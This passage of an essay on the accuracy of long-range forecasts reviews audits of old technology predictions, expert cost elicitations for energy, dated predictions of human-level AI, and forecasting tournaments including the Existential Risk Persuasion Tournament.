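Her answers would make rapid progress look slightly safer than moderate progress, though she believes rapid progress is twice as dangerous. This is because the joint probability depends on both how dangerous she thinks a scenario is and how likely she thinks it is.

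Reporting medians gives some protection against misreadings. If six out of ten people with these beliefs answer 10% for rapid progress and four answer 2%, the median is still 10%, while the average falls to 6.8%. But real respondents also differ in their beliefs, so misreadings usually lower the median somewhat.

A survey can identify people who gave joint probabilities instead of conditional ones by also asking for the unconditional probability, as long as their answers are otherwise consistent. The unconditional probability must lie between the lowest and highest conditional probabilities. Her overall chance of catastrophe is 5.1%, the sum of the last column, which lies between her lowest and highest conditional probabilities, 2% and 10%. But it is higher than all three joint probabilities, so the survey would show the mistake if she had given those instead. The dice experiment suggests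 that a few practice problems beforehand would reduce the number of people who make this mistake.

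## What audits of old technology forecasts show

Researchers have checked old technology forecasts whose dates have passed to see how many came true. Hit rates vary from 14% to 76% across these audits, partly because the auditors used very different scoring rules. Few of the forecasts included a probability, so most auditors could measure accuracy but not calibration.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

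In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) checked the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* and found that fewer than half had arrived in time.

*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", and 4 and 5 two degrees of wrong. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower and were counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, while the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.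 About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were accurate, but no more than about half were in any other field.

Whether 45% is a bad result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue that each innovation was very likely, and that they themselves would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They may have expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or only thought that 90 to 95 of them had a good chance.

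Muehlhauser infers the probability of the first hundred forecasts from a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", so their odds ran from 1:5 to 5:1, or from 17% to 83%. If the first hundred were all more likely than that, each must have had a probability above 83%. The inference is good, but it relies heavily on a casual phrase, and Kahn and Wiener also deny trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

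If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation 90%, their Brier score was

$$0.45 \times 0.1^2 + 0.55 \times 0.9^2 = 0.45,$$

against 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. If they only meant 65%, the score improves to 0.29, which is still worse. So they were overconfident on either reading, and on the likelier one they were more overconfident than most people are on quiz questions.

### What counts as a hit

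Albright's panel judged whether an innovation had arrived by 2000. Other auditors have used a harder test, whether it arrived at about the predicted time. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) audited forecasts that named a year. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Success rates were 38 to 39% for horizons of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones.

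Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much higher figure, an average score of 0.76 out of 1. They took 81 forecasts about the ground-war technology of 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists scored the forecasts from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in the world had tested and qualified a working system, offered one for sale or used one, even experimentally.

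Suppose a forecaster in 1996 predicted a technology for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, but Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because they allow an error of only 30% of the forecast horizon. For a 24-year horizon that is about seven years, so the technology would have to appear between 2013 and 2027. Both rules are reasonable. "By 2020" sets a deadline, and a technology that comes early has met it. The stricter rule matters to someone who needs to know when to build a factory or buy a weapon, and who would have been badly misled by this forecast.

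| Audit | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000, from one book | Good average rating from eight experts | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts that name a year | Within 30% of the horizon, either side | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies for 2020 | A working system anywhere by 2020 | 76%, with partial credit |

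Some other choices by Kott and Perconti make the 76% hard to interpret. They scored the forecasts in 2018, two years early. They dropped statements that were too vague to assess, and made cautious forecasts bolder by rewriting "X is possible if research succeeds" as "X will be available". They also pooled forecasters who contradicted each other, so 76% isn't the accuracy of any single view of the future. For example, one source predicted that no ground or air platform would carry laser weapons, while two others predicted an airborne laser that could destroy aircraft.

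Kott and Perconti also use another measure, which counts a forecast as correct if it pointed to a field where research had advanced and was still active. They rate 89% of the forecasts as correct by this measure. The National Academies have also argued that a technology forecast needn't be accurate to succeed. This measure may be enough for a manager choosing research projects, but it would count a forecast of human hibernation as correct as long as enough laboratories were making progress on it, even if no one had achieved it.

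Forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while forecasts about weapons, armor and vehicles averaged 0.65. Albright found a similar gap, and suggested that it arose because people in 1967 could already see computers getting steadily better and cheaper. Muehlhauser adds that it is probably easier to predict what a technology will be able to do than how it will do it, since the economic incentives attach to the result. Still, the two audits aren't independent evidence that information technology is predictable, because both cover decades in which the same trend in computer chips continued. A forecaster who expected that trend to continue, in 1967 or in 1996, was right about dozens of things at once.

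### Horizon and method

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts with shorter horizons were more accurate than those with longer ones, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Carie Mullins, a co-author, extended the work in 2012 for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarizes her findings, in which trends again did better than opinions at predicting when something would happen.

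Open Philanthropy then paid for a follow-up on long-range forecasts only. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The forecasts covered population, the economy, energy and natural resources as well as technology. Mullins's team found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess and could determine the outcomes of 435. Of those, 152 (35%) succeeded under the same 30% rule.

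This time the horizon made little difference. The success rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for more than 20. However, the rule allows a ten-year forecast to miss by three years and a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine, so similar success rates suggest that errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon. If every forecast had to come within three years, the long ones would probably have done worse.

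The choice of documents may explain why Mullins's technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time, while Fye and colleagues found only 14% at long horizons. Both used the wider window, and the 37% covers only technology forecasts, so neither the window nor the mix of subjects explains the gap. Open Philanthropy picked Mullins's documents partly for analytical rigor, and two NASA studies among them contributed 34 successes from 65 forecasts. If all 65 were about technology, as the studies' titles suggest, then leaving them out lowers the success rate for technology forecasts from 37% to about 21% (roughly 13 of 63).

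Mullins's comparison of methods has the same weakness. These are the five methods with more than ten forecasts each:

| Method | Documents | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 3 | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trends | 1 | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 5 | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 4 | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 1 | 10 of 61 | 16% |

The gap between quantitative trends and expert opinion is too large to be due to chance. But all the expert opinions come from one 1964 RAND study, which asked about things like automation and immunization. Many of the trend forecasts are UN projections of urban and rural population, which changes slowly and which census offices count. The three documents that used quantitative trends also had very different success rates of 68%, 43% and 20%. So we can't tell from the table whether the gap comes from the method,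 the subject or the skill of whoever wrote the document. Mullins looked for a combination of attributes that would predict a forecast's accuracy and didn't find one.

Two of her other conclusions are stronger than the evidence. She reports that every method beats an uninformed guess, which she estimates would succeed 21% of the time. Yet the expert forecasts succeeded only 17% of the time in the slightly smaller sample she used for this test. Her test asked whether each method was significantly *worse* than guessing, and 10 successes out of 58 aren't few enough to prove that. This doesn't show that the experts were better than guessing. (Quantitative trends, at 49%, clearly were.)

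She also concludes that forecasters are as likely to be too early as too late. She could measure this only for the 236 of the 423 forecasts in the test that had a known year for the event. Many of the other 187 were about events that still hadn't happened, so a forecaster who predicted one for 2000 was too early by an unknown number of years. She had also removed twelve outliers, whose events happened more than 23 years after the predicted date. Accounting for these forecasts would shift the result towards forecasters being too early. The size of the shift is unknown because some of the 187 were forecasts of a condition in a given year, which can be right or wrong but not early or late.

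Expertise may improve technology forecasts less than one would hope. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which is a reason for caution about forecasts of AI's effects on jobs or growth.

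### Why the hit rates are hard to learn from

Muehlhauser commissioned the 2018 audit while working at Open Philanthropy, hoping to learn how much to trust long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from old forecasts.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. The RAND study predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". It also predicted wide access to a central data storage facility between 1971 and 1991, and the decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. A 1980 prediction that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check, but even precise forecasts can be hard to check if nobody kept the right statistics.

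Most old forecasters also didn't say how confident they were, or used words like "possibly" and "likely". This is why Muehlhauser had to work hard to extract a number from Kahn and Wiener, and why hit rates can't be compared directly with laboratory calibration results.

Auditors also need a baseline to know how hard the predictions were. A forecaster can get a hit rate near 100% by making only safe predictions, such as that the world will still have cars. The best comparison would be a poll of ordinary educated people taken when the forecasts were made, or a simple extension of past trends, but auditors rarely have either. Mullins's study uses a random guesser instead, which Muehlhauser doesn't find convincing. A commenter in the forum discussion *How feasible is long-range forecasting?* argues that people care about only a small subset of all possible statements, and that we could learn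 how predictable that subset is by having well-calibrated people forecast it.

The audits also miss developments that forecasters failed to predict, because they start from the predictions that were made. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation, since failing to foresee a weapon can hurt an army as much as preparing for one that never comes. The forecasts that people remember are not a random sample, either. Isaac Asimov's 1964 predictions for 2014 got admiring press coverage fifty years later, but Kott and Perconti know of no quantitative check of them. Journalists had little reason to revisit the duller predictions of 1964.

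Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, tried to reduce this problem by choosing the forecasters before looking at their records. He hired the consultancy Arb Research to find and score predictions by Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of science fiction. Each was right on somewhat less than half of the predictions that Arb could judge. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022), Karnofsky argues that this is respectable for people who made bold claims about distant decades without much care for accuracy, and that the record gives no reason to dismiss long-range forecasts in advance.

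The programmer and blogger Dan Luu reached a much less favorable view in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, published the same year. He scored the predictions of well-known futurists such as Ray Kurzweil and Alvin Toffler, and found that most of these futurists were right about a tenth of the time or less. The people with better records tended to know their subject in detail. Luu also thought the scoring behind Karnofsky's essay was too generous.

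Karnofsky and Luu looked mostly at different forecasters, so they could both be right about their own samples. But how generously an auditor scores vague predictions can matter just as much. Suppose that of a hundred predictions, 20 are clearly right, 50 are clearly wrong and 30 are vague. An auditor who counts the vague ones as right reports 50% accuracy, one who counts them as wrong reports 20%, and one who leaves them out reports 29%. The remedy is to set the scoring rules before anyone knows the outcome, as forecasting tournaments do.

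Karnofsky's modest conclusion seems to me only partly right. If "fine" means better than useless, the audits support it, because they show that people sometimes foresee technologies decades ahead. But they don't show that anyone could tell in advance which predictions to believe, and a hit rate below one half is not reassuring when the forecasts sound certain.

### Energy costs, where experts gave ranges

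The cost of energy is one of the few subjects on which researchers have both old forecasts with stated uncertainty and a reliable record of what happened. In expert elicitations, which are structured interviews or surveys, specialists give a best guess for the future cost of solar panels or wind power, along with low and high percentiles. Costs are measured in dollars, so there is little dispute later about the outcome.

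Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition*, compared such ranges with the costs observed in 2019. They also computed what some simple models would have forecast from the data available at the time. One family of models extends the past rate of decline over time. Another uses Wright's law, by which the cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production doubles:

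$$\text{cost} = \text{initial cost} \times (1 - r)^{d},$$

where $r$ is the learning rate and $d$ the number of doublings. With a learning rate of 20%, three doublings bring the cost down to 51% of its starting level.

The simple models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the outcome nine times in ten, contained the observed cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. The experts' results fit the laboratory finding that people state ranges that are too narrow. None of the forecasts went beyond ten years, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the models would keep their advantage over thirty.

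Both the experts and the models underestimated how far costs would fall for almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think the reason is that policies and market forces changed the energy industry in ways the past data didn't reflect. Wright's law could miss such changes because it is a conditional forecast, which gives the cost if production reaches a certain level. If subsidies cause five doublings of production instead of the expected three, the cost falls to 33% of its starting level instead of 51%, even though the learning rate was exactly right.

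In a 2015 survey, wind power specialists' median forecast was that costs would fall by 24 to 30% by 2030, depending on the type of wind farm. Wiser, Rand and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 and published the results as *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs by 2050* (2021). Between the two surveys, costs fell far more than specialists had predicted in 2015. The specialists surveyed in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be about half the level forecast in 2015.

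Technology experts are sometimes too optimistic, as Kahn and Wiener were by a wide margin about most fields in 1967. The wind and solar forecasts were too pessimistic, but they all covered the same decade of generous policy and growing factories, so their errors are closer to one surprise than to many. The energy studies show more convincingly that specialists can be too sure of themselves about a quantity they know well, over ten years or less.

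Statistical ranges can stay accurate over much longer horizons when the quantity is stable. Lunsford and West (2021), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, computed the ranges that several models would have given at past dates for horizons of up to 50 years. For economic growth, inflation and growth in labor productivity, ranges meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time did so about that often in the median country. But these models extrapolate from long data series, which don't exist for a technology that hasn't been invented yet. Researchers also designed the models knowing how those series had turned out.

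### Dated predictions of human-level AI

In a paper of 1958, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. They are unusually easy to date, and two of them are fairly easy to score:

| Prediction for 1968 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997 | Wrong, by 29 years |
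| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an old open problem in algebra, in 1996 | Wrong, by at least 28 years |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Computers were composing by 1957, but critics' approval is hard to establish | Doubtful |
| Most psychological theories will take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Computer models became common in psychology but not the usual form of a theory | Wrong |

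Simon and Newell's four predictions produced no hits, or one if the auditor is lenient about the music. They gave no probabilities, but if they had given each prediction 80%, their Brier score would have been 0.64 with no hits and 0.49 with one. A well-calibrated person making four independent 80% forecasts would get one hit or none only about 3% of the time. These predictions weren't independent, though, because all four depended on methods that had worked on small problems soon working on large ones. They failed together because the methods didn't scale up as soon as expected.

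Mullins's rule would count these ten-year forecasts as correct if they missed by no more than three years. The chess prediction would therefore count as wrong, and her 23-year limit would exclude it from the statistical tests as an outlier. An audit that followed these rules would leave out some of the most instructive errors in the history of AI.

Chess also allows a comparison of methods. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that Russell and Norvig's successful 1995 chess forecast extended a trend in program ratings that began in 1965. But Russell and Norvig had thirty years of data, and the predicted event was only two years away, so comparing their forecast with Simon and Newell's doesn't show how well extending a trend would have worked in 1958. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, cites work by Stuart Armstrong and others as showing that AI predictions based on models generally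 beat those based on intuition, but that work examined only a handful of famous predictions, too few to settle the matter.

In 1965 Simon went further and wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Many people have since predicted a date for human-level AI, often about twenty years ahead. *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 such predictions and found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

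The cluster at 15 to 25 years looks suspicious because a date twenty years away is near enough to interest an audience or a funder, but far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it soon. Selection could also produce this pattern, because someone who expects AI in two hundred years has little reason to announce a date. AI Impacts compared published statements with surveys, in which researchers answer whether or not they have something to announce, and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later.

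A forecaster can keep pushing back a predicted date without being irrational. Suppose she believes that each year has a 3.4% chance of bringing the decisive discovery, whatever has happened so far. Until the discovery comes, her median is always 20 years away, since $0.966^{20} \approx 0.5$. She originally gave a 12.5% chance to sixty years passing without the discovery. If that happens, it should make her doubt the 3.4%, but it doesn't prove that she was wrong to say "twenty years" each time.

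The claim about experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed in 2016 that the published data didn't divide people into experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person argued for a prediction, for instance by appealing to expert authority. They agreed that this was an error.

AI Impacts sorted the same predictions by who made them and found that people working specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Futurists were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers. People may enter a field because they think it will succeed soon, so the early dates could reflect who chose to work on AGI as much as what they learned by working on it. Most of the 95 predicted dates were still in the future when Armstrong and Sotala collected them, so the data could not show which group was more accurate.

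## What forecasting tournaments show about longer horizons

Someone auditing old forecasts has to decide what each forecaster meant, guess how sure they were and choose a baseline, all while knowing the outcome. In a forecasting tournament, the organizers write the questions, resolution rules and scoring rule in advance, and participants state probabilities. Because everyone answers the same questions, the organizers can compare experts with generalists, and both with a simple rule such as "nothing will change".

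Organizers still choose the questions, and their choice strongly affects the scores. When most questions are about rare events, a forecaster can score well by saying "no" to everything, which wouldn't work with close calls. A Brier score of 0.10 can therefore be excellent in one tournament and poor in another, so scores are mainly useful for comparing forecasters within the same tournament.

### Political experts, one to five years ahead

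*Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock's 2005 book, reports probabilities that he collected from political experts towards the end of the twentieth century, on questions that mostly resolved after one, three or five years. The experts typically had a doctorate and had worked in their field for an average of 12 years. According to Jason Collins's notes on the book, they barely did better than someone who gives each of three possible outcomes a 33% chance. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but neither long experience nor working on the subject in question made an expert more accurate, and expertise raised confidence more than accuracy.

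*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that Tetlock's experts were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. The gap was over 20 points for long-term outcomes in their own fields, so experts who were 80% sure on average would have been right less than 60% of the time. It was about 3 points for short-term outcomes outside their fields. Because these last two figures differ in both horizon and field, we can't tell from them which contributed more to the overconfidence.

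Tetlock himself later rejected the claim, often made in popular accounts, that the experts did no better than chimps throwing darts (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). The experts struggled to beat educated people from other fields, and had trouble beating base rates on things like leadership changes and economic indicators, but those are much stronger standards than chance. Accuracy fell as the horizon grew, at a rate that varied by region and subject. The main study had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile, although readers often cite it as if it did.

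### Good calibration over a few months

Tetlock's experts also had no reward for accuracy, no training in probability and no prompt feedback. His next large project, the Good Judgment Project, provided all three. It was one of five research teams in the IARPA tournament that produced the first superforecasters. Its forecasts were so much better than those of the other four teams that IARPA stopped funding them after two years.

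Moore and colleagues analyzed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. IARPA had tried to choose hard questions by leaving out events that looked less than 10% or more than 90% likely. For each forecast, the researchers compared the forecaster's confidence in the outcome she considered most likely with how often such outcomes occurred. Average confidence was 65.4% and accuracy was 63.3%, a gap of about 2 points, compared with an average of about 9 in laboratory studies. The analysis leaves out the superforecasters from the second year on, so the result doesn't depend on them.

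The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training taught people to check how often similar events had happened before, average several opinions and use statistical models where they could. It also covered the risks of overconfidence and excessive caution, and included a practice test with feedback.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
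|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

People were randomly assigned to the training, so it must have caused most of the difference. It halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, mainly by making them less sure, and the benefit lasted through a forecasting year of about nine months. Working in teams mainly made people more accurate. These results are more encouraging than those from laboratory training experiments, where the benefits carried over to only some other tasks.

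It isn't clear that the tournament results apply to forecasts for 2050. The average question was open for 114 days, and participants saw updated scores whenever a question closed. Moore and colleagues suspect that this regular feedback was important. If it were essential, people should have become better calibrated with experience, but those with three years in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one. Perhaps knowing that they would soon be scored was enough to make people careful. Forecasts for 2050 come with neither regular feedback nor the prospect of being scored soon.

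Within these short horizons, people seem to have known how much harder the distant questions were. As a question's closing date approached, their accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate. The exception was forecasts of complete certainty, which made up 7.8% of the total and came true only 84% of the time. Forecasts at 95% came true 90% of the time. Very confident forecasts did worst when people made them early in a question's life. People who called themselves experts on a question were not clearly more accurate or better calibrated.

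### Forecasts over 25 years

While collecting his shorter forecasts, Tetlock ran two small side studies with much longer horizons. He asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group also forecast whether secession, war or negotiation would change certain borders. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers when the last period ended in 2022.

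They chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, since nuclear status and borders change slowly and for reasons that specialists have studied. They left out countries like Iceland, where the answer was obvious. The "no change" baseline gives every possible change a probability of 0%. The second baseline gives every country the true frequency of change for the period, which is an unfair advantage because nobody could have known it in advance. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better.

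| Subject and horizon | How often it happened | "No change" | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
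| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The experts clearly beat both baselines on questions about nuclear weapons at 10 and 25 years, and they also beat the non-experts. On questions about borders, everyone beat the baselines, but the experts did no better than the non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand the engineering behind a bomb much better than the politics behind a secession.

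Errors grew with the horizon in both subjects, partly for a reason unrelated to skill. More borders change in 25 years than in five, so the outcome is less certain and even the true-frequency baseline has a larger error. The border forecasters' error was about a third lower than the baseline's at five years and about an eighth lower at 25. The nuclear experts' error was about two-thirds lower at ten years and still about half lower at 25. These fractions are rough because the published scores have only two decimals. Knowledge of nuclear programs therefore kept much more of its predictive value over 25 years than knowledge of borders did.

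The nuclear experts' advantage was almost entirely in discrimination. Across the three horizons combined, miscalibration added only 0.002 to the experts' Brier score and 0.003 to the non-experts', while discrimination lowered the experts' score by 0.046 and the non-experts' by 0.023. The experts gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years, and the non-experts gave 52%.

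The low miscalibration is limited evidence of skill, because 65% of all the judgments in the study were 0%, and most of those were right. Forecasts above 50% are a better test. On nuclear status, the experts made 66 such forecasts, and the event happened in 77% of those cases. The non-experts made 83, and the event happened in only 55%. The scale went up in steps of ten points, so all of these forecasts were at least 60%, which means the non-experts were overconfident when they predicted change.

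Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for long-range expertise is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, and a little over half of the experts' advantage at 25 years comes from their higher probabilities for those three countries. The statistical tests treat 126 combinations of country, survey year and horizon as separate observations, although North Korea alone accounts for six of them. The researchers also concede that they chose predictable subjects in a calm period, and they present the study as proof that long-range skill is possible, without claiming that it's common. AI capabilities change faster than the subjects they chose, so it would be rash to expect the same success in forecasting them.

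### How risk adds up over time

The 1997 group also gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Questions like this require people to add up risk over time. If the risk in each year is $f$, whatever has happened before, the risk over $T$ years is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^T.$$

A risk of 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. On the questions about countries, people's answers were closer to the correct formula than to addition, but most of those who gave 10% or more for the first five years raised their answers too little for the later periods. The nuclear experts came closest to the formula.

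The same difference appears in the forecasts of nuclear war. The rows in italics show what each group's ten-year average would imply if the risk stayed constant:

| Nuclear weapon used in combat within | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation experts | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| *Constant risk from 5%* | | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Non-experts | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |
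| *Constant risk from 13%* | | 29% | 50% | 75% |

The experts' averages fit a constant risk quite well, while the non-experts' rise much too slowly. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the non-experts' mistake, because people who disagree widely about the first ten years can each be consistent and still produce an average below the one in italics. Readers of a survey with questions about 2030, 2050 and 2100 should still check whether the answers are consistent with a constant risk.

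No one used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the experts, who had given lower probabilities, scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the non-experts, with an average score of 0.85 against 0.73. We can't tell whether the risk was low or the world was lucky, so the experts' better score is weak evidence of how well they understood the risk.

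Even if we knew which group was more accurate up to 2022, that wouldn't help us judge whether to believe a higher or lower figure for 2097, because the two groups disagreed about the first decade but gave almost the same answer for the century.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ordinary forecasting tournaments are even less suited to questions about human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains that feedback on accuracy comes too slowly and that it's hard to find short-range questions that are informative about the long run. The XPT was an attempt to address these problems by combining short-range and long-range questions with months of debate.

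The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biological weapons, nuclear weapons, climate and existential risk in general. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce good estimates that both groups could agree on.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organizers then merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated again and revised their forecasts. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable once the answers were known, and rewards for written arguments that made other people's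 forecasts more accurate. They could not offer accuracy prizes for 2100, so participants had the weakest incentive to be accurate on the forecasts that mattered most.

The groups did not converge. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high. Both groups answered in percentages, which produced far higher figures than a "1 in X" format in the Institute's survey of the public. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments.

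Some participants later blamed the continued disagreement on fatigue, since they had been working for months by the time the two kinds of team met. Others thought such complicated disputes were hard to settle in comment threads. But most of the disagreement also remained after the smaller 2023 collaboration, which included video calls.

The experts weren't a random sample of their fields, either. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned about extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the Institute's report on the tournament. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to spend months discussing it. The 3% may therefore be higher than a typical AI researcher would have given, and the gap between the groups could be due as much to recruitment as to expertise.

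### What the first 38 results showed

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarizes scores on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores typically vary), which could easily be chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would place a typical member of this group near the bottom 3% of the tournament.

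This large gap suggests that either forecasting skill or subject knowledge helps. Yet individual participants didn't beat two formulas that require neither, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend formula.

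The choice of questions explains part of this. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that kept moving as before, and both formulas do best under those conditions. A forecast of "no change" also scores well until something important happens, which it never predicts. In Tetlock's 25-year study, where things did change in 12% to 23% of cases, people easily beat that forecast.

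The overall scores also hide large errors in particular subjects. Participants badly underestimated progress in AI. The Institute reports the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
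| MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, though they were surprised too. They gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and for the other three the ratio is between about 2 and 3.5. All four results depend on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025. If that one surprise explains them all, the evidence favors the experts by closer to 3 or 4 to 1 than the roughly 65 to 1 we would get by treating the results as independent and multiplying the ratios.

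On climate technology, participants made the opposite mistake. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture far more:

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

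In both tables the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology, so the two groups appear equal partly because their errors cancel out. Neither group may have had special insight into these technologies, and the experts may just have expected more from technology in general, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for climate. The results can't yet rule this out, but they do show that the overall tie is a poor guide to whom to trust on AI.

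Specialists were too pessimistic about solar and wind power in the energy-cost studies, but too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture here. Adjusting every forecast of clean technology in the same direction would therefore have fixed one set of errors and made the other worse.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

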